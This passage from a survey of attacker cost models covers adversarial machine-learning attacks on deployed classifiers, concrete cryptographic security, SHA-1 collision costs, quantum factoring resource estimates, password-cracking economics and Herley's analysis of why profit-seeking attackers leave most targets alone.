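A more general problem is that the break-even formula treats $q$ as fixed, whereas in the inspection game the attacker's decision depended on the defence. A company that leaves its model undefended because it measures few attacks today can't assume that the rate will stay low once attackers learn that the model is easy to fool.

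### Attacks on deployed systems

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities published a position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, they were unable to identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft an adversarial attack in the real world. Nasr and colleagues say, slightly less strongly, that there are very few such cases against production systems. They explain that using gradients is rarely the easiest way for attackers to get what they want. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can adjust the brightness, or keep trying random images until one works.

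The finding is about the methods attackers use, not whether they attack machine-learning systems. The tax fraud in China, for example, involved an attack on such a system.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of how often outsiders have the access that research attacks require. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry filled out an anonymous questionnaire, 201 of them completely. Only 4.1 per cent reported that third parties could both inspect their model and submit inputs to it, which is what a white-box attack needs. A larger share, 34.6 per cent, reported that third parties could submit inputs, whether or not they could inspect the model.

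Attackers who can't inspect a model often have to learn about it by submitting many inputs, or queries, and observing the results. Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries respondents allowed with the smallest number that published black-box evasion attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
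| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Researchers concentrated on the range of query limits that respondents reported least often, apart from very high limits. This comparison makes the attacks look less practical than they are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. On these figures, it would be possible against about 24 per cent of the respondents' systems. There was a similar mismatch for poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training data. Of 16 papers, 13 assumed that the attacker controlled 10 to 30 per cent of the data, while 71.6 per cent of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. But almost half the respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker could have tampered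 with those models earlier.

The survey measures opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Respondents could report only the forms of access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. They didn't send the questionnaire to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so its figures provide little information about companies whose main exposure is a chatbot.

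Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, most of them from a list of real-world attacks kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and asked whether each would have made sense for an attacker with a practical goal. Only one, a tax fraud, was a clear case of criminals causing a loss. Another was Google's accusation that Microsoft had copied its search results, which Microsoft denied. The other six were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had found and disclosed.

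Several of the demonstrated attacks made little economic sense. Researchers copied a commercial translation model for one pair of languages by querying it, but the commercial services covered more than 100 languages. Copying every pair would have meant repeating the attack over 5,000 times, so a thief might as well have built a translation system instead. Another team designed a printed patch for a hat that stopped a face recognition system from identifying the wearer, but anyone wearing it to avoid attention would have stood out to people nearby.

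Raff and colleagues recommended robust training in only two of the eight cases. One was an antivirus product that anyone could buy and take apart, and the other was a face recognition company that had accidentally left its code and training data exposed. For most of the rest they preferred measures outside the model, such as requiring a cryptographic key or restricting who can submit inputs. They also recommended robustness for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

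Eight cases chosen because they were documented can't show how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues also assigned the attack rates in their risk table by judgement. They cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attackers, and treat this as a large reduction in risk. The lower rate is less reassuring if failing has no consequences for the attacker, because an attacker with a one-in-three chance per attempt and five independent attempts succeeds at least once about 87 per cent of the time.

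The gap between research and practice appears widest in intrusion detection. elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed evasion attacks published since 2022, looking for ones that worked on real traffic without inside knowledge and kept the traffic valid and harmful. They discuss three that came close, each with a drawback. One changed traffic at random, which sometimes made it easier to detect. Another inferred the system's behaviour from signs such as response times, which was slow and unreliable. The third used a substitute model, and its designers had assumed access to half of the target's training data.

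They also tested how quickly an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. They trained three kinds of classifier on a public dataset of network traffic, retrained them daily, and attacked them with full knowledge of the model. Attacks based on the current model greatly reduced accuracy. When the attacker's knowledge was one day old, accuracy was back above 90 per cent for all three classifiers, even though the retraining had included no adversarial examples. Routine retraining would then force the attacker to keep learning about the model. But the experiment covered only three days of one dataset, and an attacker who could copy each new version would avoid that work.

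### Why an absence of attacks is weak evidence

Defenders may not notice an attack, because a fraud that gets past a model can look like an ordinary mistake. A company that does recognise an attack may prefer not to publicise it. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks would be, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

Raff and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample of predictions to estimate an upper limit on the attack rate. If auditors check 300 predictions and find no attacks, they can be about 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than 1 per cent of predictions. Lowering that limit to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 checks. The auditors must be able to recognise an attack.

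Attackers may also be using an easier route. In medical imaging, for example, anyone able to alter a scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record. Suppose an easy route earns the attacker 80 after costs and an adversarial example would earn 50. The defender will observe only the easy attack, however vulnerable the model is. If the defender then closes that route, the attacker switches to attacking the model and still earns 50. Raff and colleagues expect a similar shift over time, writing that adversarial attacks will eventually become the option that takes least effort as companies improve their conventional security.

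A study of Gmail's malware detection by Nasr and colleagues shows that attacking a machine-learning model can already be the easiest way in. Disguising malware from a modern scanner is normally laborious. The researchers, most of them at Google, found that small changes to a malicious file could mislead one machine-learning component and get the file past the whole system. They had Gmail's permission and targeted no real users, so the study shows that the attack was feasible, not that criminals had used it.

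Only 4.1 per cent of Grosse and colleagues' respondents reported giving outsiders white-box access, but it was easy to get in this case because Google had published the component as open-source software and Gmail was running the same version with the same parameters. The component's developers had never claimed that it would withstand attack. Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence that keeps some information about the deployed model secret, and Google put it into use. An attacker with substantial resources can still succeed against this defence, but has to change more of the file and fails most of the time.

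## Cryptography: adversaries limited by computation

Gmail's revised malware defence keeps part of its model secret, whereas cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about how a scheme works except its keys. They also assume the worst about the attacker's goals. Bellare (1999) describes the aim of encryption, roughly, as stopping an adversary who has the ciphertext from learning anything useful about the message. Formal definitions usually count a scheme as broken if the attacker learns anything beyond the message's length, whether or not that information is worth money to anyone. The attacker can follow any strategy, including one that no cryptographer has thought of.

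The definitions limit only the attacker's resources. They restrict computing time and the number of queries, in which the attacker gets a key's owner to encrypt or sign something. Together these limits form an attack budget. Most schemes need some limit, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

A scheme is asymptotically secure if, as its key length $n$ grows, the benefit of attacking it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$, for every attacker whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. This definition doesn't depend on the type of computer, but it doesn't guarantee security at any particular key length. Suppose the best attack takes $2^{n/100}$ steps. Its running time grows exponentially, so the scheme can be asymptotically secure, yet the attack would break a 2,048-bit key in about 1.5 million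 steps.

Concrete security puts numbers on an attacker's resources and advantage. A scheme is $(t, q, \varepsilon)$-secure if no attacker who runs for at most $t$ steps and makes at most $q$ queries gains an advantage above $\varepsilon$. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compared four definitions of secure encryption this way. The four are equivalent in asymptotic theory, because an attack on any of them yields an attack on the others with only a polynomial loss, but some are stronger than others in concrete terms.

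Advantage measures how much better the attacker does than someone who guesses blindly. In a standard test for encryption, the attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them chosen by a coin toss, and guesses which it was. The advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1$$

An attacker who is right 51 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.02. If the task is to find a secret key, blind guessing almost never works, so the advantage is the probability of success.

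Take a cipher with 128-bit keys for which the best attack is to try keys one at a time. An attacker who makes $2^{80}$ trials succeeds with probability

$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{128}} = 2^{-48}$$

or about one in 280 trillion. At a trillion trials a second, this attack would take about 38,000 years.

The number of queries can matter more than computing time. Bellare and colleagues analysed cipher block chaining, which encrypts long messages with a cipher that handles one short block at a time. The sender combines each block with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. If two ciphertext blocks under the same key are equal, an eavesdropper can work out how the two corresponding message blocks differ. With the 64-bit blocks of DES, the US standard cipher at the time, the chance of a repeat reaches about 39 per cent after $2^{32}$ blocks, or 34 gigabytes. A longer key wouldn't help,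 because the attack doesn't involve searching for the key.

### Reductions and tightness

Nobody has proved that breaking a cipher such as AES requires anything like $2^{128}$ steps. Most security proofs are therefore conditional. They contain a reduction, a procedure for turning any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a well-studied problem, such as factoring. If nobody can solve the problem within certain limits, nobody can break the scheme within related limits.

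A reduction is tight if the solution takes about as long as the attack and succeeds about as often. Suppose instead that it succeeds only one $q$-th as often, where $q$ is the number of messages the victim has signed. Someone using an attack that takes $t$ steps and nearly always works would have to run the reduction about $q$ times to solve the problem. If solving the problem takes at least $2^{128}$ steps, then

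$$q\,t \ge 2^{128}, \qquad \text{so with } q = 2^{40}, \quad t \ge 2^{88}$$

The proof rules out attacks that take fewer than $2^{88}$ steps. For the same proof to rule out attacks that take fewer than $2^{128}$ steps, the designer would need a problem that takes $2^{168}$ steps to solve, which means longer keys and slower operations.

A signature scheme may be stronger than its proof shows. Bellare and Rogaway's 1996 proof for full-domain hash, a kind of RSA signature, guaranteed less security than RSA itself, by a factor that grew with the number of signatures and hash computations. Cryptographers have not found an attack that exploits this gap. Bellare and Rogaway also designed a variant, PSS, with an almost tight proof.

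Sometimes the loss corresponds to a real attack. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) examines message authentication codes, which are short tags computed with a shared key to show that nobody has altered a message. A natural security proof for many users loses a factor equal to the number of users. Suppose $2^{40}$ users with separate 128-bit keys all tag the same message. Each key the attacker tries could match any of the $2^{40}$ tags, so the attacker should find someone's key after about $2^{88}$ trials. This is exactly the level of security that the proof still guarantees after losing a factor of $2^{40}$. The attacker can't choose whose key is found, so the attack is useful only to someone willing to accept any victim.

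### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

A concrete guarantee also depends on a conjecture about how hard the underlying problem is. Cryptographers usually base this on the best attack known. For instance, *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) quotes Bellare's hypothesis, in an analysis of message authentication, that "the best attack against h as a PRF is exhaustive key search". (A PRF is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.)

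Bernstein and Lange argue in that paper that such conjectures are false under the standard definitions. The literature defines $2^b$ security as the nonexistence of a fast attack that is likely to succeed, but an algorithm can exist without anyone knowing how to find it. A short program that prints two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash existed, in the mathematical sense, as soon as SHA-1 did, but nobody could write one until 2017.

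Precomputed tables give a more worrying example. The widely used elliptic curve P-256 is secure only if discrete logarithms are hard to find in a group of about $N = 2^{256}$ elements. The usual attack takes about $\sqrt N = 2^{128}$ steps. With a suitable table of $T$ entries, the attack takes about $\sqrt{N/T}$ steps, but building the table takes about $\sqrt{NT}$. If $T = 2^{80}$, building it takes $2^{168}$ steps and each attack afterwards takes $2^{88}$. A definition that counts only the running time of the finished attack treats the table as part of the program, so it includes the $2^{88}$ steps but not the $2^{168}$.

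Bernstein and Lange object that the definitions misrepresent what an attacker can do, though they do not claim that anyone could carry out these attacks. They note in their abstract that the size of the error varies with the cost metric, and they analyse several repairs. One is to count hardware as well as time. An attack that stores a table of $2^{80}$ entries and runs for $2^{88}$ steps has a product of about $2^{168}$, so its apparent advantage disappears. Another is to count only attacks that someone knows how to construct.

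In *Another look at non-uniformity* (2013), Koblitz and Menezes argue that the non-uniform model, which lets attackers use advice nobody can find, is unnatural and undesirable in proofs meant to guide practice. Rogaway had defended such proofs in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006). If the reduction is explicit, anyone who knows an attack on the scheme can convert it into a known attack on the underlying problem, so algorithms that nobody knows don't matter. This defence fails when the reduction itself requires advice that nobody can find.

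### How cost estimates age

SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. A collision is a pair of files with the same fingerprint, and can let an attacker transfer a signature from one to the other. Schneier's *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* reprints a 2012 estimate by Jesse Walker of Intel of the cost of finding one. The best attack was expected to take $2^{60}$ SHA-1 operations at about $2^{14}$ processor cycles each. *Security guru Schneier* (2012), from CWI, the Dutch institute where the attack originated, puts the cost of renting the servers at $2.7 million, falling to $173,000 by 2018. The forecast for 2015 was $700,000. The figures fall by a factor of four every three years to account for cheaper computing, but they don't account for better attacks.

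By autumn 2015 the estimated cost of a SHA-1 collision had already fallen to between $75,000 and $120,000, as Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack* reported. The researchers had improved the attack and moved it to graphics processors. In Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, Schneier explained that the old estimate had accounted for Moore's law but that improvements in attacks can't be predicted.

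The first real collision came in 2017. According to Stevens, in *First Collision for Full SHA 1*, it took the equivalent of $2^{63.1}$ operations, more than eight times what Walker had assumed. Even so, Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the 2012 cost estimate "pretty accurate". Operations on graphics processors were much cheaper than Walker had assumed, which offset the larger number of operations.

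Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, reduced the work of finding a collision to $2^{61.2}$ operations, or about $11,000 of rented computing. Extending Walker's forecast to 2020 gives about $69,000. Leurent and Peyrin also carried out a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker can choose a different beginning for each of the two files. In theory this cost $45,000, but they spent about $75,000, partly because prices were higher at the time and they wasted some computing time in preparation. They used the attack to create two encryption keys with different people's names but colliding certificates, so a signature certifying one key was also valid for the other.

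An attack can also require less computation per victim when many victims share the same parameters. The Logjam attack of 2015 targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public network. The security of the exchange depends on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, and most of the work of finding one depends only on the prime. Adrian and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), spent about a week on the precomputation for a 512-bit prime and could then break each connection in about a minute. Including the precomputation, the average elapsed time is about eleven minutes per connection for a thousand connections and about one minute for a million. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), recall that 8.4 per cent of the top million domains accepted 512-bit parameters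 in the 2015 scan, and that two sets of parameters covered 92 per cent of the vulnerable servers. When this many victims share parameters, a model that ignores the time spent on precomputation is nearly correct, although it would be unrealistic for a single victim.

### Estimates for a machine that doesn't exist

In 1994 Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, which would break RSA encryption. No existing machine is large enough to break real keys this way. Researchers estimate how many physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, a machine would need to break a 2,048-bit RSA key, the usual benchmark. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine must combine many of them into each reliable logical qubit.

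| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid, each qubit connected to its neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | Same as 2019 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | 1 month | Denser error-correcting codes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | Movable neutral atoms |
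| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips |

Only the first two estimates are directly comparable. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) kept the hardware assumptions of his earlier work with Ekerå and cut the number of qubits about twentyfold through better algorithms and error correction. Part of this reduction required a longer computation, with about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the logical operations that dominate the calculation, compared with about 3 billion before. He saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions.

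Other researchers then changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) use error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits more densely. Cain and colleagues' design relies on connections between distant qubits to do this. They also describe machines of only 11,000 to 14,000 qubits that could factor the key, though far more slowly. They report that experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms but have run error-corrected computations on at most about 500.

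Pappalardo and colleagues rely on cat qubits, which are designed to suppress bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits. Their headline estimate requires each qubit to go about 100 years without a bit-flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit has a bit-flip about once an hour, the estimate rises to around 45,000 qubits.

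The number of operations has also been falling. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, start from Gidney's circuit and reduce its Toffoli gates by letting one table lookup serve several parts of the calculation. For the same number of logical qubits, they use 15 per cent fewer gates at 1,461 qubits and 46 per cent fewer at 1,806. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used large language models to search for better circuits and got the Toffoli count below one billion with 2,433 logical qubits. How much this shortens the computation depends on the hardware, and neither result makes it easier to build reliable qubits.

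These estimates cover the resources an attack would need on a hypothetical machine, not when anyone will build one. A defender still has to act early, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Gidney supports the US proposal to deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. He doesn't necessarily expect a large enough machine by 2030, but writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

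### NIST's post-quantum categories

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for encryption and signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. It had to compare schemes based on very different mathematical problems, and estimates of the resources needed to attack them were uncertain and likely to change. NIST therefore defined five security categories by comparison with well-studied attacks, rather than requiring a fixed number of steps.

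| Category | Breaking the scheme must be at least as hard as |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a key for AES-128 |
| 2 | Finding a collision in SHA-256 |
| 3 | Finding a key for AES-192 |
| 4 | Finding a collision in SHA-384 |
| 5 | Finding a key for AES-256 |

To qualify for NIST's category 1, a scheme must be at least as hard to break as AES-128 is by key search, on every measure of computing resources that NIST considers relevant in practice. A scheme therefore can't qualify if an attack on it takes less time and hardware than the key search, even if the two attacks use the same number of steps.

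NIST also limits how long a quantum attack can run without interruption. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum method for searching keys, could find a 128-bit key in about $2^{64}$ sequential steps. Splitting the search among machines helps less than it does with ordinary computers. A hundred quantum machines finish only ten times sooner than one, so together they do ten times as much work. NIST's estimate of the total work is therefore inversely proportional to the longest permitted run. For AES-128, the 2016 estimate was $2^{170}$ quantum gates divided by that limit. NIST later lowered the $2^{170}$ to $2^{157}$ after researchers found more efficient circuits.

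That revision reduced the estimated computation by a factor of about 8,000, but the categories didn't need new definitions. If searching for AES keys comes to require less computation, the standard for category 1 falls too. But an advance that affects only the new schemes would lower their security relative to AES, and NIST would have to reclassify or withdraw the affected schemes.

### Protocols for attackers who want a profit

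In standard cryptographic definitions, the attacker has no reason to stop before reaching its limits. Garay, Katz and colleagues added such a reason in *Rational Protocol Design* (2013). In their game, the designer publishes a protocol and the attacker studies it before choosing an attack. The attacker's payoff rises if it violates privacy or produces a wrong result, and falls with each participant it corrupts. The designer tries to minimise that payoff.

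Suppose eleven organisations want to calculate a joint result without revealing their data to each other. If a majority of them are honest, protocols exist that keep the data private, give the correct result and ensure that everyone receives it. If the attacker can corrupt a majority, no protocol can guarantee all of this for every calculation. Now suppose that the attacker must pay 20 to corrupt each organisation and gains 100 by breaking the protocol. Corrupting a majority of six costs 120, so the attack loses money. The designer can therefore use a protocol that needs an honest majority, because a profit-seeking attacker won't corrupt six participants. If breaking the protocol were worth 150, the attack would be profitable and the designer could no longer rely on this.

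Garay and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, so the defender, here the protocol designer, is credited with whatever the attacker spends. As in the inspection game, this can misrepresent the defender's interests when the defender moves first. Suppose breaking one protocol earns the attacker 130 at a cost of 120, breaking another earns 40 at a cost of 20, and the defender loses whatever the attacker earns. The zero-sum model favors the first protocol because it leaves the attacker a profit of 10 instead of 20, even though the defender loses 130 instead of 40.

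Badertscher and colleagues applied this approach to Bitcoin in *But Why Does It Work?* (2018). Earlier security analyses of Bitcoin had assumed that honest participants control most of the computing power. The paper found that for some uses it is enough to assume that participants maximise their revenue, given that they pay for computing and earn rewards for adding blocks to the ledger. In research on covert adversaries, the deterrent is instead the chance of getting caught.

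### Passwords and the attacker who stops guessing

Passwords are a natural case for modelling costs, because people choose them badly and designers can't simply make them longer, as they can with keys. Websites store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who steals the hashes can test guesses on their own hardware, so the website can't limit the number of guesses. It can only slow each guess by choosing a slower hash function, which also slows its own logins.

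Let $p_i$ be the probability that a user chose the $i$-th most common password, $v$ the value of a cracked account and $k$ the cost of a guess. An attacker who has already made $i-1$ guesses expects the next one to pay for itself if

$$\frac{p_i}{1 - (p_1 + \dots + p_{i-1})} > \frac{k}{v}$$

The left side is the chance that the next guess is right, given that all the earlier ones were wrong. It usually falls at first, as the attacker runs out of common passwords.

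Blocki, Harsha and Zhou found in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (2018) that the chance of the next guess succeeding may never fall far enough to stop the attacker. Most passwords in their data follow Zipf's law, in which the first $i$ guesses crack a share $y\,i^r$ of accounts. If, for illustration, $y = 0.03$ and $r = 0.2$, a hundred thousand guesses per account crack 30 per cent of accounts, and 13.5 million crack 80 per cent. At that point the next guess has its lowest chance of success, about one in 17 million. The chance then rises, because few possible passwords remain. If an account is worth $5, the attacker has no reason to stop unless a million guesses cost more than about 30 cents. Even above that price, the attacker might accept a temporary loss to reach the more profitable guesses later.

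Blocki and colleagues applied the model to breaches at Yahoo, Dropbox, LastPass and Ashley Madison, all of which had used deliberately slow hashing. They concluded that a profit-seeking attacker would crack every password that fitted the pattern, even at LastPass, which had repeated its hash 100,000 times, ten times the minimum that NIST recommended in 2017. Here the cost model gives almost the same answer as the worst case, because the attacker doesn't stop until the passwords run out. Blocki and colleagues recommend hash functions that require a lot of memory, which make guesses expensive even for attackers with specialised hardware.

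A website can also exploit the fact that most of its own checks involve correct passwords, while most of an attacker's guesses are wrong. *CASH* (Blocki and Datta, 2016) models this as a Stackelberg game in which the website commits to a hashing method and the attacker then decides how long to keep guessing. In a simple version, the website hashes each new password one, two or three times at random, stores the result and discards the number. At login it hashes the password up to three times, stopping when it finds a match. A correct password takes two hashes on average, but fully ruling out a wrong one takes three.

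The attacker can respond by checking only the first one or two hashes of each guess, so the website has to account for this when choosing the probabilities. In tests on two large sets of password data, Blocki and Datta's method cut the share of passwords cracked by a profit-seeking attacker by up to half without raising the website's average computation per login. But the best probabilities depend on $v$, so the website has to estimate what its users' accounts are worth to a thief.

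## Why profit-seeking attackers leave most targets alone

A thief who has stolen a file of password hashes already has a list of victims, but most online criminals have to find theirs among billions of people, which also costs money. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley ask why most users neglect security, yet most appear unharmed in any given year. If each person were only as safe as their weakest defence, criminals should be robbing almost everyone.

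Florêncio and Herley argue that a criminal who attacks people in bulk can't pick out each person's weakest point. Every attempt uses resources, including those on people who are well protected or have nothing worth stealing, so the return depends on how well everyone targeted is defended. Careful users therefore protect careless ones to some extent, as long as the criminal can't tell them apart. Attackers are also scarce. Herley points out that even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them by a thousand to one, so very few users can have a persistent attacker of their own.

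### The profit condition

Herley's condition for a financially motivated attack is

$$E\{G\} - C > 0$$

where $E\{G\}$ is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and $C$ is the cost of an attempt, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Suppose it costs $10 to research the answer to someone's backup question, and one attempt in fifty leads to a theft. Each theft then has to bring in more than $500.

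Herley argues that the cost $C$ matters, though it is commonly treated as negligible. If attacks cost nothing, he says, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. He also doubts that a program that finds dozens of victims in one day will keep finding that many every day.

Hijacked computers, like stolen bank passwords, are hard to turn into money. Herley cites a network of them that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals could also sell access to hijacked computers by the thousand, but only for about 10 to 18 cents per machine.

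These prices are more than a decade old. Ransomware, which Herley mentions only as a possible strategy, needs no outside buyer because the victim pays to get the data back. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attackers who encrypt the storage beneath a company's virtual machines, so the company must pay or rebuild. Files that nobody else would buy can be worth a lot to their owner, so ransomware has probably made many more targets profitable.

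The condition applies only to attackers who want money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's article, discusses an attack on the journalist Mat Honan. The attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices, and he lost his data. He suffered no direct financial loss, and Herley thinks anyone trying to make money from the break-in would have been disappointed.

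### Scalable attacks

An attack is scalable if its total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Doubling the number of targets then adds very little to the cost:

$$C(2N) \ll 2\,C(N)$$

In this formula, $C(N)$ is the total cost of attacking $N$ people. A phishing campaign might cost $2,000 to set up and a hundredth of a cent per email. Sending a million emails costs $2,100, and sending two million costs $2,200. If only ten people in a million fall for it, the campaign makes a profit if each victim yields more than $210 on average. Researching a million people individually at $10 each would cost $10 million.

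Phishing, viruses and web pages that infect their visitors' browsers are all scalable. Herley argues that most types of attack are not, because any manual work on each target makes the cost proportional to the number of targets. Attacks that require physical proximity, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, therefore don't scale, and neither do emails tailored to the recipient. However, a scalable attack that reaches millions of people is hard to hide and alerts both defenders and rival criminals.

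An attacker who works on targets individually reaches far fewer people and so needs more from each. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that such an attacker needs victims of well above average value and must be able to identify them. Wealth and fame are concentrated among a few people, which helps the attacker find such victims. But this concentration also means that attacking an ordinary user lowers the attacker's average return, so most users never experience most targeted attacks.

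### The targeting constraint

Suppose a fraction $d$ of a population of $N$ people are viable targets, meaning that an attack on them would succeed and earn more than it cost. The attacker can't see who is viable and has to go by signs such as occupation or address. Suppose the attacker selects a fraction $t_p$ of the viable people (the true-positive rate) and a fraction $f_p$ of everyone else (the false-positive rate). The attacker then makes $d\,t_pN + (1-d)f_pN$ attempts, of which $d\,t_pN$ succeed.

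Let $T$ be the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. If an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $200, then $T$ is 1 in 20. The attacker needs

$$\frac{d\,t_p}{d\,t_p + (1-d)f_p} \ge T$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{t_p}{f_p} \ge \frac{T}{1-T}\cdot\frac{1-d}{d} \approx \frac{T}{d}$$

The approximation holds when $T$ and $d$ are both small. In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attempt in 20 has to pay. The signs must therefore be about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest (526 times without the approximation).

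For comparison, Herley gives figures for mammograms, which doctors have refined over decades using millions of known cases. Mammograms detect 94 per cent of cancers and wrongly flag 6.5 per cent of healthy women, a ratio of about 14.5. An attacker with an equally good test for viable victims would succeed about once in 690 attempts, spending $6,900 to gain $200. The attacker would break even with that test only if at least 1 person in 276 were viable.

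The attacker can raise the ratio by selecting only people who show the strongest signs, but will then miss most of the viable ones. Herley gives an example using a hypothetical test, with a success rate of 1 in 10 and a density of 1 in 100,000. The required ratio is then 10,000, which the attacker can reach only by skipping more than 99 per cent of viable targets. Two billion users would include 20,000 viable ones, and the attacker would pursue fewer than 200 of them. A tenfold fall in density therefore usually reduces the attacker's opportunity by more than nine-tenths. New attackers also face a circular problem, because they need many victims to learn what victims have in common.

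Defenders can make profitable targets harder to select. Herley suggests that banks create phantom accounts that look real but serve only to waste attackers' effort. If one in ten of the accounts an attacker selects would be profitable, adding one convincing phantom for each selected account lowers the share to one in twenty.

The constraint is less strict for attackers who can make victims identify themselves. Advance-fee fraudsters, who promise a fortune in return for a small payment, start with a mass email and put work only into people who reply. People who will pay are presumably far more likely to reply than everyone else. Someone who wants to rob a relative or a former partner doesn't have to search at all. Herley's values of $d$ and $T$ are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for real attacks.

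### Attackers who avoid work

Criminals also have to choose which software flaws to use. A flaw that lets an attacker break into a system is called a vulnerability, and code that uses it is called an exploit. Writing a reliable exploit takes skilled work, but using it on one more machine takes almost no extra work. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) ask when a mass attacker who already has working exploits should invest in another.

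In their model, the attacker pays a fixed cost $K$ for a new exploit. Revenue from any exploit decays as owners patch their machines, so that after time $t$ only a fraction $e^{-\lambda t}$ of the vulnerable machines remain open. Let $s_0$ be the share of $N$ machines that the attacker's existing exploits can break into, and $s_1$ the share with the new one added. The attacker postpones the new exploit if

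$$\frac{K}{rN} > \frac{\rho}{\lambda+\rho}\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The formula is easiest to interpret if $r$ is the discounted value of a machine that nobody ever patches. The fraction $\rho/(\lambda+\rho)$ is then the share of that value left after allowing for patching, and the attacker postpones the exploit if it costs more than the extra machines are worth.

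The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch a vulnerability that attackers are known to use is 87 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). If patching follows the model's curve, $\lambda$ is about 2.9 a year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, patching leaves only 3.3 per cent of a machine's value. Suppose there are ten million machines, worth $2 each before allowing for patching, and a new exploit costs $100,000. If the exploit breaks into an extra 20 per cent of the machines, those machines are worth about $133,000 and the attacker develops it now. If it adds only 1 per cent, they are worth about $6,600 and the attacker waits.

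An attacker who exploits a second vulnerability in the same version of a program usually reaches no new machines, because the first exploit already works on every machine running that version. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version. They also expect attackers to prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and to wait at least about 100 days before replacing an exploit that still makes money.

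Like Herley's model, this one reduces to the traditional model of an all-powerful attacker when costs fall to zero, because the attacker then has no reason to postpone any exploit, however few machines it adds.

### What two million attack records show

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on data from more than a million computers whose owners shared security records with Symantec, the antivirus company. They extracted the data in July 2013 and followed each computer for up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in their subtitle are attack records, with only 1,573 distinct signatures among them. They paired earlier attacks with later ones and checked whether both attacks in each pair used the same vulnerability.

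Most attackers kept using the same exploit in all four categories of software studied. It took about 800 days before a later attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent used the same exploit.

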